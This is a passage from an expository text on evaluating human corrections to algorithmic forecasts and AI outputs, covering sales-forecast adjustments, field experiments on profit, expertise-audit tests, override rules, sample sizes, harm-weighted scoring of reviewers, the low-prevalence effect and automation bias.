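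Upward corrections were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward corrections, particularly large ones, usually improved them. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, planners raised more than 56% of the forecasts, so they corrected more often in the direction in which they did worse.

*Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), a practitioners' article on six datasets, reports that smaller corrections led to smaller changes in performance. This supports the earlier conclusion that small corrections waste effort, but it doesn't show that they usually do damage. The advice to trust large corrections needs more revision, because it was large reductions that clearly helped. Size alone doesn't show whether a large increase reflects solid news about a promotion or just a sales team's enthusiasm.

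Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting sales. In a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a correction.

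Experiments suggest that people can misuse good information. In *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters received the average sales increase from promotions along with a statistical forecast and other material. The other material distracted them from the average, and they misinterpreted the information they received. So giving planners more information will not necessarily improve their corrections.

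### Debiasing the corrected forecasts

Fildes and colleagues also found that a debiasing procedure improved the corrected forecasts. The procedure estimates a planner's systematic error from past results and removes it from new forecasts. For example, if a planner had raised forecasts from 100 to 150 on average before promotions, and sales had averaged 120, a simple version would keep 40% of each future increase.

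Having software shrink planners' increases can fix those that are regularly too large, but it cuts a well-informed increase as much as a baseless one of the same size. It could also stop working if planners learned about it. A planner who wanted an increase of 20 units and knew the software would keep only 40% could enter 50.

Another approach is to let an algorithm learn how much weight to give human judgment. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a method called Human-Guided Learning, which repeatedly combines human judgments with model predictions while training the model. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, it was more accurate than having people adjust the forecasts directly.

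### Two experiments on profit

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether corrections are worth making, as the retailer's stock levels suggest. Two field experiments at spare-parts sellers measured profit directly, with opposite overall results.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants at a car-parts retailer could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profit overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products in their growth stage, but worse on mature and declining products.

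*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, reports a later experiment covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants at a spare-parts chain. An inventory algorithm used an automated sales forecast as its input, and merchants could change that forecast for one group of products but not the other. The two groups were similar beforehand in profit margin, stock and supplier size. Allowing the merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

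The table shows the mean squared error of the forecasts, scaled for the number of stores. "High-margin" products are the half that earned the most gross margin in the previous year.

| Products | Automated | With merchants' changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-margin | 2.55 | 1.81 | −29% |
| Low-margin | 2.18 | 2.69 | +23% |
| Growth stage | 5.98 | 2.35 | −61% |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | 0% |
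| Large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 | −9% |
| Small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 | −3% |

Only the improvements for high-margin and growth-stage products were statistically significant. Growth-stage products were 3% of the total, and their short sales history probably gave the software little data to forecast from. Merchants also had more reason to take care over high-margin products, which earned the company more.

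The merchants' changes raised profit significantly more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones. The changes' effect on forecast error was not statistically significant for either group and barely differed between them, so an evaluation based only on squared error would not have shown the difference in profit.

The gain in profit came from a small part of the product range. When Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into tenths by gross margin, the merchants' changes clearly raised profit in the top three tenths, which supplied 91% of the previous year's gross margin. The changes lowered profit in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom and had no clear effect in the others. Kesavan and colleagues calculated that limiting changes to the top three tenths would have increased the gain by about 7%. That increase may not occur elsewhere, because they estimated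 it from the same results they used to identify the best products to change.

### When a correction adds more noise than information

The appendix to the same study also explains how a merchant with useful information can still make a forecast worse. If *e* is the automated forecast's error and *h* is the merchant's change, the corrected error is *e* + *h*, and

change in error variance = var(*h*) + 2 cov(*e*, *h*)

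The variance of the changes always adds to the error variance. The covariance between the changes and the original errors is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise ones that are too low. The changes reduce the error variance only if this covariance is below −½ var(*h*). A merchant who usually changes forecasts in the right direction can still fail to reduce the error variance by changing them too far.

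These merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the automated error of −2,065, so they reduced the error variance by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,768. They had little effect on bias, so most of the improvement came from responding to individual errors.

The same figures show that the merchants' changes were only slightly too large. Multiplying every change by a factor *k* would alter the error variance by 2,361*k*² − 4,130*k*, which is lowest at *k* = 0.87. Shrinking all the changes by 13% would have reduced the variance by about 1,806 instead of 1,768, so simple debiasing would have helped much less here than for planners who regularly overshoot.

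### Why the experiments disagreed

The results were probably opposite partly because the merchants were allowed to change different things. In the 2020 experiment they overrode the tool's decisions, so they had to judge likely sales and the cost of being wrong at the same time. Fildes and Goodwin had warned that the retailer's forecasters were taking on too much by doing both at once. In the later experiment, merchants changed only the forecast and left the stock calculation to the algorithm.

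The share of growth-stage products can explain at most part of the difference between the two results. In both experiments, merchants did well on these products, but in the later one their changes also raised profit on established products with high margins, whereas Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants did worse than the tool on mature products. Differences between the tools or the merchants could also have contributed, so other retailers should not expect to gain 4.92% by allowing overrides.

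### Light-touch forecasting

A company could also restrict which part of a correction the planner makes. *Light-touch forecasting* (van der Staak, Basten and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. It found that planners were good at choosing the direction of a correction and judging the size of downward corrections, but poor at judging the size of upward ones.

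Light-touch forecasting relies on planners' sense of direction, which is a strength, but not on the size of their increases, which is a weakness. *Light-touch forecasting* reports that the method was about as accurate as traditional methods, with minimal involvement from planners. In a separate online experiment, people spent 38% less time on planning with this method than with ordinary corrections. The benefit is therefore mainly saved time, though the saving may be different in a company where planners also spend hours in review meetings.

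A planner who gets the direction right two times in three can still improve a forecast if the correction is small enough, so the finding about direction is compatible with the manufacturers' record, in which more than a third of upward corrections went the wrong way. Suppose the statistical forecast is 100 units and, when the planner wants to raise it, sales turn out to be 110 two times in three and 90 otherwise. Leaving the forecast at 100 gives an average error of 10 units. Raising it by the manufacturers' median increase, to 120, gives 16.7, while raising it to 110 gives 6.7. The planner is right about direction equally often in both cases, so a rule that limited the size of the increase would turn a harmful correction into a helpful one.

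### Few, large and well-founded corrections

Rules against small corrections save time, but they can lead planners to make corrections that are too large. If a company blocked all changes below 10%, a planner who wanted to raise a forecast by 7% might raise it by 11% instead, and would be more likely to overshoot. A company with such a rule would do better to apply it to reductions, where large changes have a good record, and to limit the size of increases.

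Choosing by product avoids this problem. Van Hove (2024), in *A planner centric approach*, sees little need to adjust forecasts for less important products, or for important ones that are easy to forecast. He describes the Low Touch Forecast, a measure used at the food company Kraft Heinz. It is the percentage of computer forecasts that planners left alone because corrections added little or made the forecasts worse. The profit experiment supports selecting products by importance, since the merchants' gains came almost entirely from products with high margins. But a planner rewarded for a high percentage might ignore news that warrants a correction, so the company would still need to check the untouched forecasts for large errors.

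There is stronger evidence for correcting the right products than for making few corrections. In the later profit experiment, merchants overrode forecasts for about 80% of established products, by roughly 13–17% on average. These changes increased the company's profit overall, even though many of them achieved nothing.

Some evidence also favours modest corrections. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) examined drug-sales forecasts by about fifty experts and found that a weighted combination of the model's forecast and the expert's was usually the most accurate. Experts with more experience, and those who departed only modestly from the model, received the most weight. The study compared experts rather than individual corrections, so its finding is compatible with large reductions being useful. An expert who usually stays close to the model may still make a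 large change for a good reason.

Large corrections to sales forecasts often helped, as they did with temperature forecasts, but in sales only large reductions helped reliably. It is harder to test whether a correction was well founded, because companies seldom keep good records of the reasons for corrections. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said that their companies recorded the reasons, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

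## How to tell a skilled correction from luck or selection

Outcomes can show whether a planner knew something useful, even when nobody recorded why the planner changed a forecast. The planner had useful extra information if their judgment still helps to predict the outcome once we know everything in the algorithm's inputs. A planner can have such information and still forecast less accurately than the algorithm, because they use the shared information badly.

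Tornadoes followed only three of the ten warnings that Finley's imagined colleague added, so the changes lowered the percentage correct. But tornadoes followed only 23 of Finley's 2,703 "no tornado" forecasts, or 0.9%. Someone who picked ten of those forecasts at random would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of finding three or more tornadoes. So although most of the colleague's changes were wrong, the colleague almost certainly knew something that Finley's forecasts had missed.

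### Broken legs

Meehl's broken leg is the classic example of knowledge that a formula lacks. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, based on facts such as his age and occupation. A researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so keeping the 84% would be absurd.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, warn that people see too many "broken legs", or special facts that seem to justify overriding a formula. Overriding it is safe in the professor's case because it is nearly certain both that he has a broken leg, which anyone can check, and that people in hip casts stay at home. When a parole board or a therapist overrides a formula, usually neither the special fact nor its connection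 with the outcome is nearly certain, and both may be guesses.

One review covered 136 studies that compared human judgments, mostly about health and behaviour, with those of formulas and other mechanical rules. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the humans were in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. Most of the studies gave the humans extra information.

Grove and Meehl deduce that overrides tend to be wrong. When a person and a formula make yes-or-no predictions, they do equally well wherever they agree, and exactly one of them is right wherever they disagree. If the person disagrees in a share *d* of all cases and is right in a share *h* of those, then

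person's share correct − formula's share correct = *d* × (2*h* − 1)

The person outscores the automated forecast only if *h* is above one half. The ties are weaker evidence against the person's skill, since they could mean that about half the overrides were right or that there were few overrides.

An overall loss can also hide good overrides. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the formula in 200 of 1,000 cases. Twenty of these are real broken legs, and the clinician is right about 18 of them. The other 180 disagreements arise because the clinician weighs the formula's own inputs inconsistently, and the clinician is right about 80 of those. The clinician therefore gets 98 of the 200 right and the formula gets 102. If the clinician had overridden the formula only in the 20 broken-leg cases, the clinician would have beaten it by 16 cases.

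Grove and Meehl raise this possibility themselves, and suggest that clinicians override a formula only when the evidence is clear-cut. They knew of no study that had tested the idea. They also give a miss and a false alarm equal weight, which would rule out the three-in-ten tornado warnings, even though those warnings were worth issuing for anyone with a cost-loss ratio below 0.3.

### Swapping judgments between matching cases

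Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that a person can pass without beating the formula. It starts from the hypothesis that the person adds nothing: among cases with the same inputs *X*, the human prediction *Ŷ* and the outcome *Y* are independent, or *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs match exactly or as closely as possible.
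2. For each pair, toss a coin, and swap the two human predictions if it lands heads.
3. Score the shuffled predictions against the real outcomes, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Find the share of shuffled sets that score better than the real predictions, breaking ties at random.

If the hypothesis is true, the two predictions in a pair are interchangeable, so swapping them should make little difference. If the real predictions beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the person was probably using information beyond the inputs. The test also works for corrections, because an algorithm that uses only *X* gives both cases in a matching pair the same forecast.

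Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. They treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome: urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome.

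| Decision | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Admitted, of those with an adverse outcome | Sent home, of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Both rules would have been right more often than the physicians, though neither is clearly better than they were. The rule with a threshold of 1 would have avoided about 190 needless admissions, but it would also have sent home about 15 more patients who went on to have an adverse outcome. Because of rounding, the number of those extra patients could be anything from almost zero to 30.

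The test then compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine characteristics. In 956 pairs, both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so swapping their decisions would not have changed the number of errors. In 42 of the other 44, the physicians had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome and sent home the one without, and in 2 they had done the reverse. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine characteristics, this result would have been like getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

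The result doesn't depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because each unfavourable swap adds one of each. Random swapping would have added about 40 errors among these 2,000 patients, with 20 people wrongly sent home and 20 needlessly admitted. The evidence that the physicians had extra information is therefore very strong, although that information changed their accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

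A better algorithm might have been able to use some of what the physicians knew. Alur and colleagues cite blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but do not count towards the score. If a patient's electronic record lists them, a formula could include them. The test's result therefore depends heavily on the choice of *X*. An office could run the test with only the algorithm's output as *X*, but then a person could pass just by making better use of the algorithm's inputs.

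The test also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is doubtful here. A patient in hospital may receive a treatment that counts as an adverse outcome, while the same patient at home might have recovered without anyone noticing. This would make the physicians look better informed than they were. The concern is smaller because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on the treatment. To explain the whole result, admission would have to multiply the odds of a recorded adverse outcome by about 21 (42/2) for otherwise identical patients, or by at least 5 after allowing for chance. So this bias could account for some of the 42 pairs, but probably not most of them.

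Differences between the hospitals could also be mistaken for expertise. If one hospital admitted more patients and also received sicker ones, pairs drawn from two hospitals would tend to favour the physicians even if none had special insight. Pairing patients who saw the same physician would rule this out, though it would leave fewer pairs.

### Cases the algorithms cannot tell apart

Exact matches are hard to find when the input is an image or a long medical record. Even with nine simple characteristics, 265 of the 1,808 possible pairs in the emergency-room study were not exact matches. Near matches are acceptable if people's judgments change only gradually with the inputs, but the guarantee weakens as the paired cases become less alike.

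Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look instead for groups of cases that a chosen set of algorithms cannot distinguish. Within each group, the covariance between the outcome and any of the algorithms' predictions is at most a small number *α*. The algorithms may sort cases into groups very well, but they add almost no predictive value within one.

The next step is to check whether the human predictions still vary with the outcome inside the group. If they do, a simple regression of the outcome on the human prediction will do better there than any algorithm in the set. For outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1, its mean squared error is lower by at least 4 cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α*. The factor of 4 arises because the regression removes cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² / var(*Ŷ*) from the error, and the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most ¼.

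They tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, comparing how well three radiologists and eight algorithms from a public competition detected a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did not clearly differ. But all eight algorithms classified the lung as collapsed in 148 patients (29.6%). The published rates imply that it had collapsed in 106 of these patients and not in the other 42.

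| | Collapsed lungs identified (of 106) | Other patients identified (of 42) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which they set to zero when every patient gets the same answer. By percentage correct, two radiologists did as well as the algorithms and one did worse. Radiologist 1 avoided 18 false alarms but missed 17 collapsed lungs, so replacing the algorithms' answer with this radiologist's would do harm if a miss matters more than a false alarm.

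The radiologist's answer is still useful as information. The lung had collapsed in 79% of the patients whom Radiologist 1 called positive and in 49% of those called negative, compared with 72% of the whole group. Replacing a constant 72% with these two probabilities lowers the Brier score by 0.016, from 0.203 to 0.187. The formula's lower bound for this gain is 0.012 if *α* is negligible. The gain matters only to users whose threshold for acting is between 49% and 79%. A doctor who would treat at 10% would treat everyone in the group whatever the radiologist said.

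The reference answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the apparent skill may come from habits that radiologists share. On the other hand, the three radiologists saw only the X-rays, whereas in a hospital they might also have known the patient's symptoms.

A second experiment shows more directly that people can be less accurate than an algorithm and still add information. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The best-performing set of people was right 67.3% of the time, while an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time. But within every subset of photographs that the algorithm treated as nearly alike, people's guesses helped predict success.

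### When an override rule helps

An office whose staff have useful information still has to decide when they should use it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses a simple rule in which a person sets a cap that replaces the algorithm's output whenever the output is higher. In its example, software recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon, but the station manager caps it at $5.00 because a station around the corner charges $4.80.

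With *A* for the algorithm's output, *H* for the cap and ℓ for the loss from a decision, the average gain is

gain = E[(ℓ(*A*) − ℓ(*H*)) × 1{*H* ≤ *A*}]

The last term is 1 when the cap takes effect and 0 otherwise. The gain therefore depends only on the cases where the cap changes the decision, and someone who forecasts poorly in general can still set a useful cap. A cap that is never below the right answer can only help, but one high enough to guarantee this may rarely take effect.

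Chen and colleagues conclude that a cap usually doesn't help a good algorithm with plenty of data. Suppose the algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging *n* observations with a standard deviation of *σ*, and a person sets the cap without using those data. The cap is sure to help if its mean squared error when it is too low is at most *σ*²/(2*n*). If *σ* is 20, a cap that is sometimes too low can be off by about 1.4 units with 100 observations and still meet this condition, but by only 0.14 units with 10,000, and human knowledge seldom improves at that rate.

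They describe three exceptions: the algorithm leaves out something important, such as a competitor's price; it uses the wrong relationship between the variables; or its data contain errors. More data of the same kind would not fix any of these.

The smoke in Spokane was an exception of the first kind. Capping the high at 75°F under thick smoke would have improved the forecast of 87°F, no matter how many smoke-free days the statistics were based on. The forecaster would have been using a fact missing from the model, whereas setting a minimum above the 39°F forecast for Dallas–Fort Worth would have meant acting only on surprise.

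### Missing forecasts, unequal cases and hidden outcomes

An office can't make any of these comparisons if it overwrites the original output. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design, each adjustment creates a new version and leaves the original forecast in place. The system also records the new value, the reason and supporting evidence for the change, who made it and when. They have tried their forecasting prototype only on synthetic data, so there is no evidence yet that the records improve planning.

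Comparisons between people can mislead even when the records are complete, because managers may give the hardest cases to the best staff. Suppose a senior and a junior reviewer each check 1,000 cases:

| | Easy cases: errors left | Hard cases: errors left | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 1 of 100 (1%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 9.1% |
| Junior | 18 of 900 (2%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 3.3% |

The senior reviewer does better on both kinds of case but appears almost three times as bad overall. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend reporting results by difficulty and by how cases were assigned, instead of just ranking the reviewers. Assigning some cases at random would be better still, because nobody can be sure they have measured difficulty correctly. People who can skip cases have a similar advantage, so Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could withhold judgment but the formula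 had to predict every case.

Luck can mislead an office that picks its best corrector from past results. If 100 people each make 20 overrides by coin toss, about two of them will get at least 15 right. Grove and Meehl make a similar point about clinicians who believe the studies don't apply to them, although only one or two in a hundred might beat the formula. An office should test the people who appear to be its best correctors on new cases before giving them more freedom to override.

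Corrections can also change the outcomes used to judge them. Suppose customers want 100 units of a product and the software forecasts 100, but a planner lowers the forecast to 60. The company stocks 60 and sells them all. Measured against sales, the planner's error is zero and the software's is 40, although the planner was wrong and the company lost 40 sales. Kazemzadeh and Naderi would mark such periods as affected by stock shortages instead of treating sales as demand.

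The opposite can happen with warnings. If a forecaster's override prompts a town to close its floodgates in time, the streets stay dry and the warning may look like a false alarm. Scoring the warning against the river level upstream of the gates would avoid this. Weather forecasts avoid the problem because they do not affect the weather, and Alur and colleagues (2024) likewise point out that reading an X-ray does not change whether the patient has the disease at that moment.

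Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose an algorithm approves 1,000 loans and a loan officer refuses 50 of them. Of the 950 people who receive loans, 38 default, or 4%. If 10 of the 50 refused applicants would have defaulted, the officer picked out people with five times the default rate of those who received loans. If only 2 would have defaulted, the officer did no better than chance. The bank's records would be the same in both cases, so to find out which is true, it would have to approve a random sample of the refused applicants and accept some extra defaults.

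The emergency-room study avoided most of this problem because the hospitals could see whether the patients they sent home came back. They might still have missed a patient who went to a hospital elsewhere.

### How many failures it takes

Suppose an automated system fails once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of the failures. An office measuring the catch rate learns almost nothing from the 999 cases without a failure. The table gives the usual 95% margin of error, assuming failures are independent and the office eventually finds them all.

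| Cases reviewed | Expected failures | Margin on a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | ±31 points |
| 40,000 | 40 | ±15 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 400,000 | 400 | ±5 points |

After 40,000 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Comparing two reviewers takes even more cases. An office would need about 90 failures per reviewer, or some 90,000 cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%.

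The office can measure the harm from needless changes precisely, but it will have only a rough estimate of the benefit from the reviewer's corrections. If the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the ordinary cases, 40,000 cases are enough to estimate that rate to within about 0.14 percentage points.

Showing that the reviewer has some skill takes far fewer failures than measuring how much. Suppose the reviewer flags 1% of ordinary cases and catches 5 of the 10 failures in the first 10,000 cases. Someone who flagged 1% of cases at random would have about a 1 in 40 million chance of catching at least 5. This rules out luck, but the reviewer may still be using information that was already in the inputs. Ruling that out requires matching cases, which may be scarce if the failures are unusual.

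### Pooling, near misses and case review

Pooling records from several offices or years gives a larger sample of failures, but they may not all count as separate evidence. Suppose ten offices each have four failures, and their true catch rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin for the average of all such offices is about ±19 points, compared with ±15 if every office had the same rate. The average may also be a poor estimate of the rate at any of the ten offices. Failures with a common cause may also overlap as evidence, because a forecaster who notices smoke one day will probably remember it the next. Forty failures in two smoky weeks may provide little more evidence about the forecaster's skill than two or three separate episodes would.

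Smaller errors can also supply cases. If temperature errors of 12 degrees occur once in 1,000 days but errors of at least 5 degrees occur once in 50, an office can collect 40 of the smaller errors in 2,000 days. It then has to assume that people who catch 5-degree errors also catch 12-degree ones. That is reasonable if both come from the same fault, such as a model that handles low cloud badly, but much less so if the largest errors have a different cause, such as smoke. Checking whether the catch rate rises or falls with error size would help, although the trend might not continue to the largest errors. Planting known errors would also supply more cases, if reviewers treated them like real ones.

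In a case review, reviewers take a few corrections and examine what the person knew at the time. They can check the broken-leg conditions directly, by judging whether the special fact was reliable and whether its connection with the outcome was well established. They should rely on notes written before the outcome, since it is easy to invent a good reason afterwards. Even honest notes may list irrelevant cues, like those that sales planners responded to.

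Group discussion can make a review worse. Meehl (1973), in *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, complained that intelligent, rational people seem to think less clearly when they meet as a group, though he presented this as an impression, pending proper research. Reviewers can guard against it by writing down their judgments separately before they meet. They should also see failed corrections and unchanged forecasts mixed in with the successes, with the outcomes hidden. They could then establish that a forecaster lowered the high for Spokane because the model had left out the smoke, but not how often the same forecaster would notice other omissions.

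## Scoring people who check the output of AI systems

Doctors now check AI suggestions about scans and edit clinical notes that software has drafted. Their corrections differ from a weather forecaster's because many of the outputs are either right or wrong, and some mistakes matter far more than others. A tenfold error in a dose can be fatal, while a misspelling in a patient's street name is a nuisance. Counting corrections gives both errors the same weight, so a better score adds up the harm that the corrections prevent.

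### Harm averted

Suppose an AI system's errors fall into severity classes. Class *k* contains *n*ₖ errors, each of which would do harm *h*ₖ if nobody corrected it, and the reviewer catches a share *c*ₖ of them. The reviewer's contribution is

net harm averted = Σ *n*ₖ *c*ₖ *h*ₖ − harm from wrong overrides − cost of review

A catch means both noticing the error and fixing it. A wrong override is a change that makes a correct output wrong. All the terms have to be in the same unit, such as money or the harm done by one minor error.

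Suppose 100,000 outputs contain 1,000 minor errors that each do 1 unit of harm and 10 severe errors that each do 1,000 units. Without review, the errors would do 11,000 units of harm in total.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors caught | 800 (80%) | 300 (30%) |
| Severe errors caught | 2 (20%) | 7 (70%) |
| Errors corrected | 802 | 307 |
| Share of all errors | 79% | 30% |
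| Harm averted | 2,800 | 7,300 |
| Share of all harm | 25% | 66% |

The last row is a skill score, with harm as the measure of error and the unreviewed output as the baseline. A corrects far more errors, but B prevents more than twice as much harm. A catches 500 more minor errors and B catches five more severe ones, so B is the better reviewer whenever a severe error does more than 100 times the harm of a minor one. People who disagree about the exact weight can still choose B if they all put it above 100.

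The table leaves out wrong overrides. If B needlessly changes 1% of the 98,990 correct outputs, at 1 unit of harm each, B loses about 990 units and keeps most of the lead. But five changes that each did 1,000 units of harm, such as deleting a correct record of a serious allergy, would eliminate the lead. Wrong overrides therefore need severity classes too.

The cost of review can also change whether a reviewer is worth hiring. If checking each output costs 0.03 units, the whole job costs 3,000. A is then not worth hiring, despite correcting nearly four-fifths of the errors. B still produces a net gain of about 3,310 after subtracting the cost of review and the losses from wrong overrides. Hiring both wouldn't help. If A and B miss errors independently, together they catch 86% of the minor errors and 76% of the severe ones. This averts 8,460 units, only 1,160 more than B averts alone, and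 adds another 3,000 in costs.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, suggest composite measures of this kind for work such as radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error may do extremely serious harm. They point out that keeping a human in the process may make sense if the human reduces the number of very bad errors, even when the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average.

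### Where the analogy with forecasting breaks down

A temperature forecast can be checked against a measurement the next day, but a doctor who changes an AI-drafted note may never find out whether the change was right, because no instrument records what the note should have contained. Some errors don't even have an agreed definition. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once.

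The usual substitute is a panel of experts, like the five radiologists whose majority vote supplied the reference answers for the chest X-rays. When real errors are rare, even a small error rate in the panel can make a reviewer's measured catch rate much too low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the panel misjudges 2% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the correct ones. It will identify 98 of the real errors, but it will also label 198 correct outputs as wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of real errors and needlessly changes 1% of correct outputs will have changed only about 80 of the 296 outputs the panel labeled as wrong, for a measured catch rate of 27%. If half the outputs had been wrong, the measured rate would have been 78%.

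Errors can also be correlated. An AI system may repeat the same mistake in every similar case, so the ten severe errors in the example could all come from one fault, such as misreading a new unit of dosage. B would then tend to catch all ten or none. B's expected score would not change, but the severe errors would contribute either 10,000 units or nothing. Worse, doctors may make some of the same mistakes as the AI. The reviewer and the panel would then both accept the wrong output, and the hospital's records would show no error.

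*For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors were common, though, so the people checking the notes had good reason to look for them. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly difficult to spot, since the reader has to recognise what is absent. For example, a doctor who edits a note hours after the appointment might not remember that the patient mentioned chest pain.

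In a simulation described in the same review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would come to an hour and a half for 20 patients.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result, which Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. When they cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

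If the same rates held for people checking AI output, a trial in which half the outputs were wrong would greatly overstate how well reviewers do in practice. Reviewers in the trial would catch 93% of errors. If 1% of outputs were wrong in practice, that catch rate would imply 7 missed errors in every 10,000 outputs, but reviewers would actually miss 30. A less accurate AI system would still be worse, because if half its outputs were wrong, reviewers would miss 350 errors in every 10,000 outputs, even with the better catch rate.

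Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found this effect in trained radiologists and US airport security staff. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of real targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, radiologists have missed as many as 30% of targets and baggage screeners as many as 95%. Those are the worst figures reported, and rarity can't be the only cause of the misses, because some tumours and weapons would be hard to see even if they were common.

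Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before they report a target, or be less drawn to the features that targets have. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

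Most attempts to eliminate the effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, splitting the image in half, and making them wait before answering. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did eliminate the effect. But this method flags an item in every image, and the effect came back when a later experiment had people then decide whether the chosen item was a target.

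AI can also change how rare the targets are among the cases a person checks. If software sorts mammograms by risk, some lists will contain far more cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for calling a scan abnormal. The low-prevalence effect suggests that radiologists would miss a smaller share of cancers in the high-risk list and a larger share in the low-risk one, so a hospital would need to measure catch rates in both.

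Nearly all of this research concerns searching for objects in images. The effect could be larger or smaller when people check whether a paragraph is true.

### Following wrong advice

Someone who checks an AI system usually sees its answer first, unlike a baggage screener, who looks at a bag without knowing the answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer and disregard evidence against it. Aviation researchers described it long before radiologists began to use AI.

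The clearest experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the suggestions for the first 10 scans were all correct. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

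The last column of the table combines the two published rates, assuming they apply to those 40 scans.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the 40 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied the suggestions would have been right 70% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists caught about 2.4 of the 12 wrong suggestions and overrode about 5.7 of the 28 right ones, so their review made the results worse. The very experienced radiologists caught about 5.5 and overrode about 5, so their corrections and mistakes nearly cancelled out.

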